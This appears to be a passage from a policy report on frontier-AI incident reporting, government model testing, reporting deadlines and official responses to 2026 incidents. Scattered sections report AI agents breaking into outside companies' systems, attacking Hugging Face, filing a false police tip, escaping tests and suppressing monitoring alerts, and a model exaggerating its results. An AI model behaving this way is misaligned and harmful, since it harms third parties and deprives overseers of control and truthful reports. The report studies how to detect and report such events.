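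Its reference list marks some sources with an asterisk, and nearly all of these come from AI or security companies. Counting the marks in the two sections on dangerous capabilities, and in the main exhibits within them, gives a rough measure of how much of the evidence is corporate:

| Part of the review | Sources or passages cited | Marked as above |
|---|---|---|
| Section on cyberattacks | 92 | 32 (35%) |
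| Section on biological and chemical weapons | 81 | 18 (22%) |
| Chart of scores on cyber tests | 4 | 1 |
| Chart of scores on biology and chemistry tests | 4 | 4 |
| Table of trends in cyber threats | 19 | 16 |

The shares for whole sections overstate the role of frontier developers, because they include security firms such as CrowdStrike. In the table of cyber threats, only three of the 16 company passages come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and six come from Microsoft.

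But the shares don't show how heavily some conclusions depend on developers. The chart of cyber scores draws mostly on benchmarks that academics and government researchers built, but the chart of biology and chemistry scores uses only figures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published. The finding that state-linked hackers use AI also relies on companies' own reports.

Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had contributed only modestly to the growth in data theft. They warned that threat-intelligence reports rarely allow confident attribution, since a rise in attacks could have other causes. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, so some companies commented on an assessment that used their own evidence, though the writers had full discretion over the content.

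### Two claims traced from company to official text

In its November 2025 account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical work". The review describes this as a threat actor automating 80–90% of "the effort involved in an intrusion". This wording is broader, because people also chose the targets and built the framework that ran the attacks. The review's cyber section also omits Anthropic's observation that Claude often exaggerated its results.

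The summary box at the top of the section states the claim more firmly than the body does. The body attributes the figure to "one AI developer", without naming Anthropic. The box refers, without attribution, to a real incident with "humans intervening only at critical decision points". An official who read only the box would take one company's contested account as an established fact.

Bengio and colleagues reported the other claim more accurately. When OpenAI released GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, it treated the version that reasons before answering as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Bengio and colleagues quote those two words and use OpenAI's phrase "precautionary approach" to describe the safeguards. Their list of main developments also says that testing "could not rule out" meaningful help for novices.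 An official reading their account would learn roughly what OpenAI had claimed.

One sentence on biological weapons deserves more suspicion than either. It cites a study in which models without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stand in for the steps of acquiring a bioweapon. Only the reference shows that the study comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. The earlier studies that the review cites found little or no effect. The randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, which also found no clear benefit, came out in the same month as the review, apparently too late to be included. So the strongest evidence of real-world help that officials received in February 2026 was a developer's test of its own model.

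### What governments learn from their own tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is "primarily based on aggregated results from our internal evaluations" of more than 30 systems since November 2023, rather than on company disclosures. Its results are therefore easier to compare across companies than those in system cards. The institute's study of novices writing virus-recovery plans also gives British officials evidence of how much AI helps with biological tasks that doesn't depend on a developer.

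Readers outside government get less from it because AISI avoids comparing named models or developers and withholds the details of its most sensitive tests. A hospital's security team could learn from it that models are improving quickly at hacking, but not which model to worry about.

Governments can also use information that companies don't have. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. American national laboratories and the US testing centre, CAISI, have also worked on chemical and biological tests with classified data. A developer can't easily assess whether its model's answers contain weapons secrets that the developer isn't allowed to know, so the government's own tests are the better source of evidence in this area.

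The findings sometimes also appear in company documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found. An assessment that cites both AISI and one of these cards could therefore count the same finding twice.

Outside tests carried more weight than company reports in these official assessments of hacking ability. Company documents mattered more on malicious use, which a laboratory test can't reveal, and on biology in assessments outside Britain. The two sources aren't fully independent, because AISI has no direct regulatory powers and its tests rely on companies' willingness to give it access.

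### Choosing what to test

There is little public evidence that disclosures guide testing. AISI tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills soon after Anthropic announced the model, but it may have planned the work before the announcement. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that financial regulators began asking for more information about frontier models as more financial firms got access to Mythos, which suggests they found the public information insufficient.

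Incident reports could help testers most by showing them what their methods miss. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final result. An agent asked to book a flight would pass if the booking was correct, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. An agent that submitted a real form before correctly filling in a practice one would also pass. Anthropic's visa applications would have been a reason to record and grade every step. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

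### What decisions have rested on

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director had reportedly been briefed on the technical capabilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which it attributed to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* instead traces the restrictions to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Neither account gives a safety finding by Anthropic or government testers as the main reason for the restrictions.

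Disclosures have had a clearer effect on arguments in legislatures. The day after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representative Jay Obernolte cited the announcement at a House hearing to argue that CAISI's work was urgent, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, although he thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. The administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that more money would help, because government struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry.

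Because that disclosure described an attack on a real company, a congressman could understand it without the technical help needed to interpret a table of benchmark scores.

### Whether the agencies can read what they receive

CAISI, which the Associated Press calls an independent division of the Commerce Department, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October. AP reports that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer had put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, counting an extra $5 million that CAISI gets this year from a government loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

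If CAISSI had to pay for the model access METR used in its short investigation of the Hugging Face attack, twenty-five such investigations would use up CAISSI's annual allocation before it paid any salaries.

The centre has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but its leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the parent institute, took over as acting director. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

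It has also stopped publishing its model assessments. The administration ended their release in June, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The testers may still be finding things officials need to know, but the companies, defenders and researchers who could check those findings no longer see them.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told AP in November that staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics fear that the White House could change or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

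Both effects are plausible. The June export decision suggests that distance from the White House reduced the testers' influence. But if they report privately to political staff and publish nothing, outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring assessment reflects the evidence. Publishing assessments again, with sensitive details removed, would ease that problem wherever in government the testers work.

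The reports that California requires go to Cal OES, not to CAISI. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), so a large developer on the default three-month schedule would have sent about three summaries of risk from internal use by November.

It isn't clear how Cal OES handles the disclosures. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote still listed how to sort information about AI incidents as a design choice facing California. Michael Chen, another of the report's writers, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least one person with relevant expertise. But few people understand these documents, and AI companies hire them too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's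 advisers, is at OpenAI.

The EU AI Office is better placed than either American body because it has access to unpublished reports and the Commission can test models. Outsiders cannot easily judge how thoroughly the office reads the reports it receives. So far, no public assessment of frontier AI risks appears to draw on them.

As a result, reports and the expertise to assess them are often in different agencies. AISI and CAISSI have testers but no legal right to the filings, which go to Cal OES, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no testing programme. To close a similar gap in the federal government, CSET proposed, much as O'Brien and colleagues had, that an office such as CAISI receive sensitive reports and pass them on. Governments could also share reports with each other this way. If Cal OES sent a developer's internal-use summary to CAISSI, people who had tested that company's models could judge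 whether it was plausible. Legislators would probably first have to extend SB 53's provision for sharing incident reports to cover the summaries.

### Looking for traces of confidential filings

Confidential filings would most naturally influence California's own policy. On November 18, the California governor's office justified stronger rules by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped tests and exploited outside systems, in an announcement reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The public already knew of many such incidents from companies, victims and researchers, so Newsom could have made the same argument if Cal OES had never received a report.

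No other public assessment is known to rely on a confidential filing. This is only weak evidence that the filings are useless, because the laws that require them also keep them secret. Officials could be using them privately and may have good reasons for not saying so. CSET suggests that a government might want to be vague about a new capability for a while to give policymakers time to respond, but warns that too much secrecy breeds mistrust.

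Cal OES could warn water companies to expect a certain kind of attack without naming the developer whose filing prompted the warning. No public warning of this kind appears to have come from a filing under SB 53. From 2027, Cal OES's annual reports should show whether it has received incident reports that were not publicly known, though the public might still see no sign of the internal-use summaries.

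## Reporting deadlines and the speed of open-weight releases

A report that officials read and understand can still come too late. Before anyone can prepare, the developer has to notice the hazard and report it, and the agency has to pass the information on or publish it. Each step reduces the time left to prepare before open-weight models catch up. Frontier AI laws mostly limit how long a developer may take to report, which was rarely the longest delay in the 2026 cases.

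### The deadlines in law and in Congress

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the statute, which CounselStack reproduces, allows only 24 hours. That report goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, not necessarily to Cal OES. The 24-hour rule will rarely apply, because most events count as critical safety incidents only after someone has been hurt.

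The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the incident section of the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. A regulator would presumably count from whichever came first, though a developer might claim that it could wait for its own determination. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same deadline but avoids the ambiguity by using only the reasonable-belief test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for the Illinois duties.

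The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories, which depend on the harm and run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Rule | Deadline | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
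| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Enacted; duties begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Applies to signatories |
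| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, and sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Bill in Congress |

Congress has been moving towards shorter deadlines. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that the draft Great American AI Act allowed 15 days and that a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident in the FRONTIER Act don't require any harm to have occurred. The White House task force has demanded that companies report "immediately", without specifying a number of hours or days. According to Hoefer, the task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process.

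### Reporting duties in other countries

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, searched the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and Japan. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents. Only six of the 27 state a period:

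- Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours.
- A Brazilian rule on AI in the courts allows 72 hours.
- The other three are European: the Code of Practice and two provisions of the AI Act that don't set the deadline for general-purpose models.

Nineteen of the provisions state no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. The EU can fine companies that breach its reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the duty itself sets no fixed deadline. The deadlines in days come from a code that companies may choose not to sign.

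A company can still breach a reporting duty that has no stated period, contrary to what Schwab and colleagues argue, because no regulator would have to accept a six-month wait as free of "undue delay". But a company could plausibly defend a wait of several weeks, which is a large part of a four-month lag.

None of the 27 provisions creates a binding duty to report a near miss. South Korea's guidance for the financial sector comes closest, because it calls for companies to report as soon as they think a serious incident may occur. This trigger would suit early warning, but the guidance is voluntary and covers only financial companies.

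### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI's estimated average lag of about four months is for general ability. For hacking, the most direct measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

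One set of tests consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other tests were simulated network attacks, including The Last Ones, which each model attempted ten times. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

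| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

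AISI concluded that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer range describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. The simulated attacks provide weaker evidence because AISI used only a few, and a model may stall in a long attack because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

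The two kinds of test give different estimates of how long defenders have. Commey points out that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion by itself. Based on AISI's results, a software maker worried about flaw-finding has about four months, while a company worried about autonomous intrusions has closer to seven.

The true lag may be shorter than AISI measured, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and so probably understated their capabilities slightly. AISI also warned that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. The lag will be longer for some attackers, who will need time after a large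 open-weight model's release to obtain the hardware to run it.

Attackers may also pay less once an open-weight model has caught up. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

The legal deadlines are short compared with these lags. California's 15 days is about an eighth of a four-month lag and a fourteenth of a seven-month lag. If California adopted New York's 72-hour deadline, officials would gain 12 days, or a tenth of the four-month lag.

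### Where the time went in 2026

In the cases that developers have dated, noticing the event usually took far longer than reporting it.

| Case | When it happened | Developer found out | Developer told the victim or the authorities | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First break-in during Anthropic's tests | January | August | Unclear | September |
| Three later break-ins | From April | Late July | July 27, for the two victims it could reach | July 30 |
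| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | Early October | October 9 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July | July 20 | By July 21 | July 21 |

Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the false tip and no more than about two weeks to tell the police. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay. Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline, and the police would still have waited more than two months. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal followed a similar course. It began in June, and the notices continued until September 10, at least 72 days later.

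Anthropic took even longer to report the break-ins. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* dates the earliest of the first three that Anthropic found to April, so about three months or more passed before Anthropic notified anyone. Anthropic found the January break-in at least six months after it happened, which is longer than open-weight models take on average to catch up with closed ones. The longest delay was for the visa applications, most of which Anthropic disclosed after about 14 months.

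The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because the victim noticed it. But OpenAI took about three months to disclose the message boards that its agents had used in May, and METR didn't publish its fuller explanation of the attack until August 26. California's law allows but doesn't require a developer to amend its report when it learns more.

Other kinds of AI incident also take a long time to become public when disclosure depends on the press. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days, or more than five months, across 75 self-driving vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports. A few very late reports may have raised this average, and vehicle accidents are unlike agents escaping from tests. Still, the finding suggests that officials who rely on the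 news will often learn of an event after the average open-weight lag has passed.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

A deadline that runs from discovery does not limit how long discovery takes. Suppose agents run by two developers each break into another company's system on the same day. The first developer searches its records every week and finds the break-in on day 7. The second searches every three months and finds it on day 90. Under a 15-day deadline, the first can lawfully report as late as day 22 and the second as late as day 105. A 72-hour deadline would move these dates to day 10 and day 93, so the second report could still arrive about three months after the break-in.

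The second developer also spends less on searching and postpones the bad publicity. A developer that never searches may never have to report. Anthropic, for example, began its large review only after OpenAI's disclosure.

The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois helps when a company has seen clear signs of an incident and avoids confirming it, but not when the company hasn't looked. The earlier exposure model, in which the report arrives on day 15, also leaves out the delay before discovery, because it starts counting when the developer discovers the incident.

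To deal with slow detection, lawmakers could start the reporting period on the date when a reasonably careful developer would have found the incident, although regulators and companies would argue about that date. They could also require developers to search their records on a minimum schedule, which would be easier to check as long as developers also had to keep the records. The Illinois law already requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, but it does not set how often the developer must look for them. From 2028, annual auditors in Illinois will be able to see unredacted documents, so they could at least check whether a company does the searches it has promised.

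Companies also need less reason to fear what they find. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would stop governments from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. It would also bar courts from admitting the report as evidence against the developer, though investigators could still build a case from other sources. This would make early reporting less risky, but a company that prefers not to know would still have no duty to look for incidents.

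### Passing reports on and publishing them

None of the three state laws, in California, Illinois and New York, sets a deadline for an agency to forward a report. Illinois has much the same rule as California on forwarding incident reports. New York gives its office more freedom, because the office may also share summaries of risk from internal use with other government bodies. When deciding whether to share, the office may consider how severe the incident is and whether the danger continues. That could make New York's filings more useful as early warning than California's, if the office shares them promptly.

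The AI Incident Reporting Act is unusual in giving the receiving agency a deadline. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. Including the developer's seven days, Congress could wait up to 9 days in urgent cases and 37 in others. But Congress doesn't fix vulnerable systems such as hospital computers, and the bill allows the department to share reports with other agencies without requiring it to.

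Annual summaries are too slow for defenders. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, New York's on January 1, 2028, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. An incident that a developer reports in January could not appear in a summary for almost a year, and by then open-weight models could have caught up with closed models released as late as that summer.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out after California's SB 53 took effect and before the first summary was due.

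### Starting the clock when a capability appears

The state deadlines don't cover the discovery of a dangerous capability. In California it might first appear in an internal-use summary, and a three-month schedule could use up most of a four-month lag. The AI Incident Reporting Act would instead make some capabilities reportable in themselves. A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department if it knew or reasonably believed that its model could, for example:

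- seriously assist cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- help people develop or obtain biological or other weapons that they couldn't otherwise make
- greatly speed up AI research without being prompted to, in a way that could seriously affect public safety

The bill also covers near misses, but only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented a serious harm. Its sponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. By late August the bill had two Democratic co-sponsors, and PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on it.

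If an open-weight model matched GPT-6 Astra four months after Astra's release, OpenAI's August warning, which came 27 days before that release, would have lengthened the time to prepare by about a fifth.

An early reporting deadline will produce some false alarms, because models' skills improve gradually during training and tests give uncertain results. The bill reduces this problem by accepting incomplete first reports and requiring updates. A harder problem is that OpenAI's warning was precautionary. A company in the same position could say that it had failed to rule out a capability but didn't "reasonably believe" that its model had it, and so had nothing to report. Requiring developers to report any dangerous capability they can't rule out would close this gap, but it would also lead to more reports.

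The seven-day deadline would also start only when the developer tested the model, so a company that waited until the end of training to test could still report late. A fixed testing schedule would limit that delay. If developers had to test every 90 days, a capability that appeared just after one test could go unreported for at most 97 days, provided the next test detected it. With monthly tests, the limit would be about 37 days.

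## Whether warnings change outcomes without power to act

Shorter deadlines and regular testing would warn officials sooner. But most agencies that learn about a dangerous model have no authority over its developer, and few have authority over the banks, hospitals and software makers the model could endanger. The events of 2026 show how much officials, companies and volunteers could do without that authority.

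### Failures of warning and failures of response

Scholars of intelligence distinguish two ways an attack can surprise a country. In a failure of response, people able to respond get a usable alert but don't act on it well. In a failure of warning, they never get a usable alert, and more reporting can fix only this kind of failure.

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had many signs of Japan's intentions before December 7, 1941, including decoded diplomatic messages. But the signs that pointed to Hawaii were lost in what she called noise, the many signs that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. On November 27 the navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning", but it named places such as the Philippines and Borneo as likely targets. The army's commander in Hawaii, who received a separate alert, prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close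 together so that guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb.

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence, more often than from the people who collect or analyse it. Leaders have to weigh each warning against the burden of responding and the false alarms they have already had. An agency that raises the alarm more readily will miss fewer attacks but produce more false alarms, and Betts thought no reorganisation could remove that dilemma.

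Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares successful attacks with attacks that officials prevented. It finds that general warnings rarely led to effective action. Prevention usually took a specific warning and a leader willing to believe it. Six months after Pearl Harbor, for example, American codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to have his aircraft carriers waiting.

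Most model reports contain only general warnings. Hospital staff who read that a new model can break into major browsers know that the danger has grown, but not which of their machines to fix.

### What officials can do without regulatory power

Officials with no power over AI developers have five main levers:

- *Alerting defenders.* An agency can tell hospitals or water companies which flaw to fix.
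- *Funding.* It can pay people to repair shared software, or buy medicines in advance.
- *Procurement.* A government can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't meet its security conditions.
- *Publicity.* Officials can embarrass a company into changing its practices.
- *New law.* They can use a warning to persuade legislators to create the missing power.

Some agencies also have power over those at risk. A bank regulator can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model, but it can require a bank to strengthen its computer systems.

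### Banks and software makers after Mythos Preview

Financial officials reacted to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement in April 2026. Finance ministers discussed it at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Washington, and the US Treasury encouraged major banks to test their systems before any public release (MyJoyOnline, *Finance ministers and top bankers raise serious concerns about Mythos AI model*). Canada's banking regulator emailed banks' technology chiefs about the model in April, and the email became public in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). The regulator warned that advanced AI could leave banks less time to find and fix flaws (The News International, 2026, *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos*).

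In May, Anthropic agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses the model had found. Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and also chairs the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial regulators from the G20 countries, had asked for the briefing (The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*).

Ministers and regulators did not need power over Anthropic to act, because its announcement and willingness to share were enough to prompt them. The regulators' power over banks may still have made banks take the warnings more seriously. The effect on the banks' security is much harder to judge. Anthropic reported that the model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but no regulator appears to have published how many flaws banks fixed.

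Software makers provide better evidence. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

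Progress was slower in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to these projects. A mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) reproduced the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones on its dashboard:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
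| Flaws fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws had no known fix more than five months later, a delay longer than the average open-weight lag. The real unfixed share may be smaller, because some reports were false alarms and Anthropic may not notice every fix. Fixes also protect only the people who install them.

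Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust data it wouldn't release. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger in September, when its dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity's company sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these counts against the ledger.

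The main obstacle was the maintainers' time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough. Companies repairing their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Government money for maintainers would probably have protected more people than another alert or a new power over Anthropic.

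### A warning that named the flaw

In October, defenders received a much more specific warning. Researchers at the companies Calif and Wiz had used AI tools in mid-August to find two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose language is known. The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. OpenAI led a coalition that worked on the problem for two months before it became public, according to KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*.

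The PHP Foundation planned to release fixes on October 22 but released them a day early because information leaked and Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack (Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*). The FBI and the National Security Agency told website operators to update at once or go offline. Governments across Europe took sites down that day. Singapore's cybersecurity agency worked through business associations to reach small firms that might not know they used PHP, according to CNA's *Singapore organisations urged to patch critical PHP flaws immediately amid cyberattack threat*.

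This was the kind of specific warning that Dahl found effective, and many organisations acted within hours without a legal order. CISA gave US federal civilian agencies three days from October 26 to update and only encouraged everyone else to do so (ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*).

But the warning also reached attackers. Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the announcement and millions afterwards. Nimitz could prepare at Midway in secret, but a public fix shows attackers where to look. Many defenders couldn't respond because 1.5 million of the 2.6 million servers surveyed were running PHP versions with no fix, according to Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk*. Hackers used the flaws to help break into 25 servers in four countries, including some linked to a US government-affiliated organisation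 (Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*).

No frontier AI law produced this warning. The researchers used commercial AI models, and the coalition followed the software industry's usual practice of telling a program's maker first.

### The June suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a legal power over Anthropic, requiring the company to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*). The models went offline on June 12 and returned on June 30 after an agreement with the government.

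No alert could have stopped use of the models so quickly. But the suspension also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without notice, including people who might have used the models for defence. Anthropic disputed the government's reason, describing what triggered the suspension as a narrow way around its safeguards. Hersman compared the process to a "pickup game", in which each side made up the rules because they had no shared facts.

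Commey analyses how such a restriction can backfire. It delays only people who have no other way to get an equivalent model, so if sophisticated attackers can steal or copy one before ordinary defenders can get one, it delays the defenders more. In Commey's baseline, defenders wait longer, about 1.43 years on average, but this is an assumption. A restriction can still stop less capable criminals who have no alternative, so an 18-day suspension may have prevented some misuse, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

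Officials also influenced companies without formal power. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. It also told OpenAI to hold off releasing GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*. Leicht thinks companies agree partly because they share the government's concerns and partly because they fear what it might do if they refuse. The June suspension gave them more reason to fear it. In October, Jay Clayton told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected to patch their systems (MeriTalk). Anthropic would have had less reason to listen to an agency that couldn't harm its business.

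### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's admission in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face led to investigations in several states. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, after a group of states demanded more information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

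In his November lawsuit, Bonta asks a court to make OpenAI monitor its systems and test its models in secure environments. He also wants $2,500 for each violation (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)) and any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

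The lawsuit depended on both disclosure and legal power, since press coverage alone could not have made OpenAI answer a subpoena. Bonta relied on general laws that existed long before SB 53. His evidence includes OpenAI's own reports, and he cites its October admission that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also had leverage from a binding agreement with security commitments, which OpenAI signed in 2025 when he cleared its corporate restructuring (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico).

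The federal response is harder to link to the attack. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the leading AI companies, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI's disclosure. On November 5 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. The department's components must, when asked, notify the task force before opening an investigation, and National Law Review expects this to slow some investigations.

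The European Commission had the strongest powers on paper. It could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had also notified EU authorities of the attack. By mid-November the Commission didn't appear to have announced an order, a fine or a formal investigation over it. It may be asking questions in private, but California's older consumer law has so far led to more visible action.

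Publicity affected what OpenAI asked for. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI wanted the rule to cover conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack but probably not Anthropic's visa applications or its false police tip. Legislators would still have to adopt the proposal.

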